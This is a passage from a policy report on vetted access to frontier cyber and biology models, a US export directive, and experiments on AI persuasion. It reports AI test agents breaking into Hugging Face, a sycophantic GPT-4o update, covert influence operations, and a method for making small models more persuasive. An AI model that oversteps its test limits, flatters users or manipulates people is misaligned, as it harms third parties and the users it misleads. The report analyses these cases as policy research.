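| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, the work they do, secure accounts | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | A record of authorised testing, background checks on staff | Two weeks, but reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test systems such as power grids, and work that the tier below doesn't allow | None |

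An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an industry accreditation. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Glasswing's members move straight into the top tier, but Anthropic tells new applicants that most infrastructure operators don't need that tier.

OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak and its tiers Blue and Red. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, while Red is for businesses, with a few exceptions. According to its guide, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A paid contract does not guarantee approval.

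OpenAI has required more vetting as its models have improved. In August it delayed its flagship model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September with the ordinary cyber safeguards on. By the end of November, Blue users got fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval. To get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they had to use Red itself. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model, required another approval on top of Red.

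The biology programmes mainly admit established institutions. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for work such as drug discovery and genomics, on 16 April. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first customers. OpenAI reserved access for organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health and have strong security. In June it opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). University laboratories in the United States can apply through a separate plan, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anthropic now gives life scientists access to Mythos 5.2 through a similar programme.

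These rules would keep out someone like Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria using an invented letterhead, but they would do much less to stop an insider like the probable sender of the anthrax letters.

#### What the approved users achieved

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months. Mozilla reported fixing 271 flaws in Firefox that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's researchers used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the developers fixed it. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system.

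Most of these figures come from the companies selling the models and count flaws found rather than flaws repaired. Mozilla's figure is the most useful because it counts repairs, which protect everyone who uses Firefox, including people who will never qualify for access to Mythos.

GPT-Rosalind is harder to judge. OpenAI published test scores with the June update, but better scores don't show that the model will lead to new drugs, and nobody can count the attacks that the access rules may have prevented.

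#### Admitting enough defenders

Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio compares how much a restriction reduces misuse with how much it reduces legitimate use, which helps in judging how strict the vetting should be. Suppose, for simplicity, that a company blocks all advanced hacking requests from people it hasn't approved and none from people it has, and that every defender's work is equally valuable.

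| Defenders approved | Attackers approved by mistake | Targetedness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1% | 5.0 |
| 80% | 10% | 4.5 |

A programme that admits few defenders is barely better targeted than a ban. Once the company is keeping out most attackers, it improves the ratio much more by admitting more defenders than by catching the last few impostors. But the ratio doesn't show how much damage the admitted attackers could do. Ten times as many get through in the bottom row as in the row above, which would matter a great deal if each could do enormous damage. Strict vetting therefore makes more sense for engineering viruses than for finding ordinary software flaws.

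Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members. By headcount its ratio was almost exactly 1, but headcount understates the programme's benefit because it chose the makers of widely used software, whose repairs protect many other people. Starting with them was sensible, but the programme needed to expand.

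### The government's order

The US president issued an executive order on 2 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for certain exports without setting a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could let any foreign person use Fable or Mythos, even one of its own employees. The letter applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad.

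Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied with the US order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a possible way round Fable's safeguards on hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written evidence. The government had not published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right.

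The department then authorised Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June the department withdrew the directive.

A shutdown for everyone has a targetedness ratio of 1 under Anderljung and Hazell's definition, because it stops all use and all misuse. The shutdown was therefore worthwhile only if the two models would have done more harm than good during those 18 days. That is possible if the way around the safeguards was serious, but the government gave the public no evidence of it.

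The directive would have been poorly targeted even if Anthropic had blocked only foreigners, because it would have shut out a Japanese hospital's security staff while letting in an American criminal. Checking nationality may be reasonable if the main worry is foreign governments, and American police can at least reach most Americans. But a foreign government can recruit an American or steal an American's account.

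Export controls on software have worked poorly once copies were circulating, but this one worked immediately because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. The same arrangement makes the power easy to abuse. A government that can cut off a model with an unpublished letter could do so because it fears an attack, or to punish a company or pressure an ally.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set out in law that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would suit Anthropic, which could then contest a decision, but would also protect everyone else who depends on the models. By December the government had a quieter role, reviewing every application for Specialized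 Access with Anthropic.

### What happens after a refusal

A defender whom Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Applicants who miss a higher tier can still receive a lower one. But Anthropic's rules do not provide for outside review, and the company can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Under OpenAI's guide, approved users can contact support if the model blocks a clearly defensive request, but the guide sets out no appeal for rejected applicants.

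Some secrecy is reasonable because, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, screening works best when people don't know the details, much as speed cameras catch fewer drivers when their locations are known. This justifies hiding how a company detects attackers, but not refusing to tell a rejected hospital that its certificate was out of date. A company could tell applicants what was wrong with their evidence and let an outside reviewer see the rest of its reasons.

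A defender or attacker rejected by one company can try the other, so the more lenient company partly sets the standard for both. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, and a common minimum standard would reduce it. A shared blacklist would be riskier, because one company's mistake could shut a defender out of both.

### Complaints about the gatekeepers

#### Improvised rules

Both companies changed their rules several times in 2026. OpenAI's August announcement offered Red access to approved individuals, but by November individuals could no longer apply. Within six months, Anthropic went from picking partners itself to publishing a list of requirements. The government had no settled approach either. Justin Hendrix titled his June article for Just Security "The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook".

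Some of this improvisation was unavoidable. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with three newer versions between June and November, so a detailed law written in April would soon have been out of date. The companies could still have published their criteria earlier, because even rules that may change next month are easier to follow and criticise than no rules.

#### Defenders left out

Axios reported in August 2026 that many defenders had found the leading models refused ordinary security work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate work would go to the weaker model. Anderljung and Hazell's test is meant to expose this loss of legitimate use, which most affects people without a famous employer.

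The companies have since addressed part of this complaint. A freelance researcher can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access with a passport and a paid account, and expect a decision in about two days. In August Anthropic also announced grants for open-source software security. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the grants would pay for work such as patching widely used projects.

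OpenAI also lets approved security firms use its restricted models on behalf of clients that can't run the models themselves, such as small water companies, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. Anthropic approves similar services. These clients still have to find and pay a firm, so the arrangement helps most where a grant or a government covers the bill.

#### Dependence on the United States

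Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos Preview. Within days of Project Glasswing's expansion, the Commerce Department's letter barred all foreign nationals from access to Anthropic's newest models. American organisations were then the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

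A foreign government that builds its defences around an American model can lose access to it overnight, for reasons it may never learn. The review of top-tier applications creates a similar but smaller problem. A European bank that wants its testers to probe the interbank payment system has to accept a review involving the US government, and may have to tell that government which weaknesses it is worried about.

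The shutdown was short, and a country could prepare for another by keeping contracts with several suppliers. That would help if Washington acted against one company, as it did in June, but not if it acted against all the American ones. Nobody can recall a downloaded open-weight model, but many of the best are Chinese, so some governments will hesitate to use them for sensitive work, though they could keep one in reserve. Cutting off allies gives them a reason to want open-weight models, which works against any American effort to limit the spread of those models.

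#### Commercial advantage

Axios called the AI companies "kingmakers" because they decide which security firms get the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also let the companies present themselves as careful while charging for the restricted models, at a time when both were considering selling shares to the public.

Scarcity doesn't seem to have kept prices high. Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) once the free credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 started at $8 in November. This cut of about two-thirds suggests that competition and cheaper technology affected the price more than exclusivity did.

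The conflict of interest is clearer in the rules on what other companies may sell. Anthropic's own tool for scanning code, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2. An outside firm needs Anthropic's approval for each security product it wants to build on the vetted models, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. There are good safety reasons for this, since the firm's customers haven't been vetted, but it also means Anthropic sets the terms on which other firms can compete with its own product.

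There is no evidence that Anthropic has refused a rival for commercial reasons, but without outside review a rejected rival couldn't find out whether it had. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be ideal for running large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. If that body also decided on admissions, it would remove most of the suspicion of commercial motives. By December Anthropic was still deciding on admissions itself, with the government involved only at the top level.

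### When the gatekeeper causes the harm

All these rules concern customers' access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. An independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI contained the agents and later paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks.

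Stricter vetting of customers would not have prevented this, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during the company's own test. A company that restricts access keeps the most capable and least filtered versions of its models for itself, and nobody checks its staff's experiments the way the company checks an applicant's. People who argue for limiting access to a few holders usually assume that the leading companies are safe, but this attack came from one of them.

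Honest customers could have a similar accident. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from "misuse or misalignment", in which a model pursues something its user didn't intend. It said it would require individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys from September to protect against stolen accounts, but it only encouraged customers to use a mode that checks an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them. After the Hugging Face incident, that check seems at least as important as the keys.

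The access rules could also apply to the company, which would isolate its tests as strictly as it tells customers to and let outside inspectors confirm it. Anderljung and Hazell also mention an American law that lets credit card holders dispute fraudulent charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. A similar rule could make an AI company pay for break-ins by its own agents, even if no one had been careless. It would work for a loss the size of Hugging Face's but, like other liability rules, not for one larger than the company could pay.

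## Measuring how persuasive AI is

The vetted programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI cover hacking and biology. Whether to restrict persuasion in a similar way depends partly on how much an AI system can change what people think or do, which researchers have measured in several large experiments.

In a typical experiment, researchers ask people how far they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. One group has a written conversation with an AI system that is trying to persuade them, and the other chats with one about something unrelated. Everybody then rates the statement again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything but the conversation, so the difference between their final ratings is an estimate of its effect. In better experiments, researchers ask the same people again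 weeks or months later.

A cheaper method is to show people a message and ask how persuasive it seems. OpenAI relied mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model in 2024. Chen, Kalla and colleagues object that these ratings rarely reflect whether a message changes anyone's mind (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025).

The 100-point scale is easy to misread. An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 50, or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy, and someone who crosses the middle may vote on other grounds or not vote at all. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) writes that people often profess a belief to show which group they belong to, and that such beliefs are probably easier to change and matter less.

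### The main experiments

In the simplest experiments, people read a message that an AI system had written. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that such messages shifted attitudes even on polarised subjects like an assault weapons ban. More recent work has focused on conversations with AI systems.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold ten-minute written debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's age, politics and other personal details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds of a participant moving towards its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. The researchers detected no advantage over a human when GPT-4 lacked the details too. They measured opinions only before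 and just after the debate.

The evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive is weaker than it first looked. The original paper said that GPT-4 with personal details significantly outperformed GPT-4 without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error in that paper, and the corrected difference is not statistically significant.

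*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, for about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by almost 12 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but Hackenburg's experiments were large enough to detect much smaller differences.

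*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot changed people's views of candidates before real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters less than two points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around ten points. Lin and colleagues say the effects were larger than those video advertisements usually achieve. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign.

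#### AI against debate champions and canvassers

These experiments did not show whether AI could beat skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

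| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row shows the results for 43 debaters who returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The practice didn't significantly improve their results. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

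AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The format may have exaggerated the gap a little, because the humans couldn't paste in prepared answers, as a campaign worker normally could.

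In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

### How long it lasts, and whether people act

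In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again. AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the donors received a new £1 bonus, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

More of the effect remains when researchers follow up sooner. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and according to one summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third remained after a similar time. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only about 0.01% of it would remain after ten months. The actual figure was 14%, so the fading probably slows down. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different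 models and people.

The small lasting effect counts against the suspicion that participants in these studies just tell researchers what they want to hear, because few people would remember to do that ten months later.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant giving a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people many facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight methods at getting signatures, though it still raised the share who signed by 16 percentage points.

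Attitudes changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who were already sympathetic. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its supporters to vote than by using it to argue with opponents, and a survey of attitudes would largely miss this effect. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the same method may not work for something as demanding as joining a strike.

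### Which ingredients a restriction could reach

Controls on chips would make sense as a way to limit how persuasive AI is if bigger models were much more persuasive. The 2025 experiments compared model size with other ways of increasing persuasion, including post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

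| Change | Extra shift (points) | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 | A few large companies |
| A hundred times the computing power | 3.2 | Possibly nobody yet |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 | The developer |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 draft replies, on open models | 2.3 | Anyone with the weights and suitable data |
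| Telling the model to argue with facts | 2.3 | Anyone |
| Giving the model personal details | 0.4 | Anyone who has them |

Larger models are more persuasive, but only slightly. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment with single messages from 24 models, found an even smaller effect of size. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the difference seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic. Once a small model can do that, extra size adds little. So chip controls would limit persuasion much less than hacking.

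The personal data used in these experiments, such as age, political party and a short explanation of the person's views, also added little to persuasiveness. An assistant that had read someone's messages for a year would have far more information about them, and these results don't show how persuasive it could be with that.

#### Training a small model to persuade

The most important finding for open-weight models is that Hackenburg and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, Llama wrote at least a dozen possible replies and the second model chose one. This raised Llama's effect from about six points to about nine.

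This result is a warning about small models, but the second model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could have refused to train it. By late 2026, a good open-weight model could probably replace it, and then no company would be able to refuse. The small model also matched only a model from 2024, so the result doesn't show that a small model can equal the ones that beat the debaters.

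Training on conversations with measured results may be the closest thing to a control point. Training the models only to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations gave no significant gain, so the scores used to teach the second model which replies worked seem valuable. The UK AI Security Institute refuses to share its transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a persuasive model. But replacing the data wouldn't be expensive. 56,000 conversations would cost roughly £110,000 before fees, assuming ten minutes each and the £12 an hour paid in the 2026 experiments. A company with a popular chatbot wouldn't have to pay participants at all.

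#### Whether persuasive models are less accurate

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbots in the voter study were least accurate when they supported right-wing positions.

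The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many arguments, though, because a model probably runs out of good ones. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." When the researchers told one model to make things up, it told more falsehoods but was no more persuasive.

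A rule that AI systems must be accurate would therefore protect people from false beliefs without making the systems much less persuasive. Audiences can't be relied on to enforce the rule, because in the 2026 experiments, whether people felt their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. However, some of the models were more accurate on average than the humans, so accuracy at this speed seems possible.

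Limiting how fast an AI may write removed its whole advantage over the debaters, so this restriction looks more promising at first. But a slowed-down AI could still hold a million conversations at once, while a debater can hold only one.

### Outside the laboratory

All these participants were in paid studies and had agreed to a conversation. A campaign has to find people and get them to talk, and Chen and colleagues tried to estimate what that costs. In their own experiments, a chatbot changed opinions on immigration and other issues about as much as a video or a campaign advertisement did. They then recruited people through advertisements on Meta, which cost $3.68 per conversation, or $2.64 when they offered people a dollar to take part. Assuming that one conversation in 20 produces a lasting change, they estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

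Those figures make the chatbot look better than the evidence supports. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisements and assumed that the chatbot's full effect would carry over. With 14% for both, the advertisements cost about $7 per voter and the chatbot about $340 to $530. For people who chose to talk to the chatbot, 14% may be too low, and newer models would probably do better. The estimate is still a poor reason to think that chatbots have made it cheap to sway an election.

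The bigger obstacle is getting people to talk to the chatbot. The paid offer on Meta reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the offer to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Roughly 1,200 of those would be in Arizona, which Joe Biden won by 10,457 votes in 2020.

Covert campaigns have had similar trouble finding an audience. In May 2024 OpenAI described five influence operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its models to write posts and comments. It saw no sign that the models had brought any of them a much larger audience. In 2025 Anthropic reported on a firm that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts. The accounts exchanged messages with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. Companies see only what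 happens on their own services, so these reports leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model privately. The reports also count clicks and followers, which are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

One unauthorised experiment came closer to measuring that. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users award a mark to anyone who changes their view. The researchers claimed in a draft paper that the accounts earned these marks several times as often as ordinary users. They decided not to publish it after an outcry over the deception, so no reviewer has checked the claim. The forum's moderators learned about the accounts only when the researchers told them.

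Hackenburg and colleagues write that by 2026, political campaigns and covert operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, as well as to post content. One of their sources is a case study by Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and the company has an obvious interest in a good result.

Election results alone can't be used to measure how persuasive AI is. After the American midterms of November 2026, officials know how many people voted for each candidate, but not which of those voters had been talking to a chatbot or what they would have done otherwise. A campaign could measure the effect of AI messages on turnout by sending them to a random half of its list and comparing how many people voted in each half, since American states record who voted. It would have to use surveys to measure the effect on people's choice of candidate, because ballots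 are secret.

### Assistants and companions

Barnes argued in 2021 that regular conversation with an AI system was a bigger worry than single messages. Strangers who try to change someone's mind in a few minutes usually fail, and she thought evolution would have made people hard to manipulate that way. She pointed out that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, but nobody can hire enough of them to change a country's politics. An AI system that people talk to every day would remove that limit.

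Barnes described two forms this could take. One is a companion that, after some months, influences a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. The other is an assistant that earns trust by being right about things its user can check, such as train times and recipes. The user then believes it about things they can't check, and lets it choose and summarise the news. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming possible well before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called the numbers "very made-up".

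Either kind of system can keep its influence by persuading people to trust it and come back before the effect wears off, so the fading in the recent experiments is less reassuring. A shift that shrinks to two points after ten months matters little if it came from one conversation, but the owner of an assistant that people use daily could renew it every day.

Barnes also thought this could happen without any plan to manipulate people, because a company that trains a system on customers' ratings will tend to get one that tells customers what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and the company partly blamed the extra weight it had given to users' thumbs-up ratings. Some users also became attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it that August, so many protested that the company brought it back for paying customers.

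It is much less clear whether attachment to a chatbot changes people's politics. A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025, with nearly 1,000 people, found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The trial didn't track political opinions, and the link with loneliness may exist because lonely people use chatbots more. A proper test would give people assistants with different political leanings and follow them for a year, which would be slow and ethically awkward. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

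Barnes seems to have been too sceptical about short conversations, since even a few minutes with a 2025 model had a measurable effect. Her argument about long relationships remains plausible but mostly untested. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is partisan. An assistant with a hidden leaning could therefore be more effective than one that campaigns openly, and its users would have less chance to object. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, a chatbot that said it was an AI persuaded people just as well as one that claimed to be human.

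### How the harm differs from a weapon's

The harm from persuasion is harder to count than the victims of a nuclear explosion or an epidemic, because it comes in small amounts, spread over many people and mixed with the effects of everyone else's arguments. The earlier formula for the chance of a catastrophe is of little use here, because there may never be a single event that counts as a catastrophe.

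Much of the harm from persuasive AI is reversible, unlike the release of a virus, because most of the effect of one conversation fades and people can hear the other side. But what people do while persuaded may have lasting results, so an AI that persuades voters in the week before a vote doesn't need its effect to last. Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016 by 51.9% to 48.1%, so two voters in every hundred changing sides would have reversed the result. No AI chatbot was involved, but the decision has outlasted the persuasion that preceded it.

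Harm from persuasion is also very hard to trace to one user. The anthrax letters left spores that investigators could trace. But even in a controlled experiment on persuasion, researchers can't tell which participants changed their minds because of the AI, only that one group moved more than the other on average. Outside an experiment there is no comparison group, so a government that suspected such a campaign might find the fake accounts and still be unable to show that they had changed the result.

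## Deciding whether few or many should hold persuasive AI

Restricting access to persuasive AI reduces the danger of a flood of disinformation from many holders, but it increases the danger of government control over what people believe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe both dangers.

Even a useful product could give a government this control. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an authoritarian state offering an AI fact-checker that corrects most common misconceptions but lies about the state's human rights violations. People would have good reason to trust it because its answers would be correct whenever they could check them.

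Hendrycks and colleagues recommend a balance between access and surveillance. They would like a democratically accountable body to control any extremely dangerous systems, but they don't say who should hold persuasive AI until such a body exists.

### A simple contest

Suppose two sides are trying to persuade the same people, and each side's influence equals its share of the total persuasive effort. Economists use formulas like this to study lobbying. If side A's effort is a and side B's is b, A's share is:

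a ÷ (a + b)

Two ordinary campaigns, A and B, get 50% each. If A has a tool that makes its effort three times as strong, its share rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. If B then gets the same tool, A's share falls back to 3 ÷ (3 + 3), or 50%. So a second holder cancels the first one's advantage, which doesn't happen with a virus.

The threefold advantage is an illustration, and any real advantage may be smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than even expert humans in written conversations, but Chen and colleagues found that it had no consistent advantage over a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

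Sharing persuasive AI helps only those who get it. If ten speakers have equal influence, each has a 10% share. If nine of them then triple their influence with the tool, the tenth's share drops to 1 ÷ 28, or under 4%. A small charity without the staff to use persuasive AI could therefore be worse off when everyone else has it.

The formula also shows only who has more influence. Two liars with equal tools get 50% each, and their audience is no better informed.

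### Where the contest is unfair

The contest assumes that both sides address the same audience, get equally many messages to it and gain nothing from being right. These are A's shares when both sides have the tool but one assumption fails:

| Change | A's share |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| A gets ten times as many messages to the audience | 91% |
| Half the audience hears only A | 75% |
| B is telling the truth, which makes its effort 1.5 times as effective | 40% |

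A gains as much from having half the audience to itself as it did from having the only tool. This is the main weakness of the argument for spreading persuasive AI widely. Publishing a model's weights gives a rival the tool but not an audience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week. A student group with an equally persuasive open-weight model would still have to find people to use it on.

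#### Whether people notice a bad adviser

People could protect themselves by dropping an assistant that misleads them. Jones and colleagues tested this by having people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of the questions with an AI. The AI always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others.

When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the AI that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Voters rarely get such prompt feedback. If an assistant misleads a voter about a tax plan, she may wait years to see the results, and economists may still disagree about them.

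#### Whether truth has an advantage

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

When an ordinary version of GPT-4o was allowed to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. If these effects are treated as efforts in the contest, the side arguing against the theory gets a 52% share, so being right hardly helps it. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the effects fell to 4.6 points for the theory and 11.0 against it, which would give the side arguing against it a 71% share. These shares are rough, because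 no participant heard both sides argue on equal terms.

The instruction to be accurate worked partly because the model sometimes refused to promote the theory, or began arguing against it once it started listing real facts. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model's arguments for the theory still raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

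AI arguments against false theories changed what people were willing to say publicly more than arguments for them did. The share of people who would publish a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, and rose by at most nine points after an AI argued for it. The posts were only mock-ups, but people may be more careful with their reputations than with their private beliefs.

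#### Corrections and debates

Costello and colleagues also tested whether a second AI could reverse the first one's effect on people's beliefs. They told people that the first AI had misled them, and a second conversation then corrected its false claims. In the experiment with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the first conversation raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 19.2, to almost six points below where it began.

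This is encouraging, but the experiment favored the correction. It came immediately, nothing followed it, and the researchers had just announced that the other side had lied. Outside an experiment, many people who hear a falsehood never hear the correction. People may also keep needing AI corrections, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports that the conversations didn't lastingly improve people's ability to judge claims for themselves.

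Akbir Khan and colleagues tested something closer to a fair contest in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judges hadn't read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But each question had a right answer, and the debaters could support their claims with quotations that software had checked against the story. Many political disputes have no right answer and no comparable way to check claims, so competition between persuaders is probably less helpful for finding the truth in politics than it was in this experiment.

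### The case for few holders

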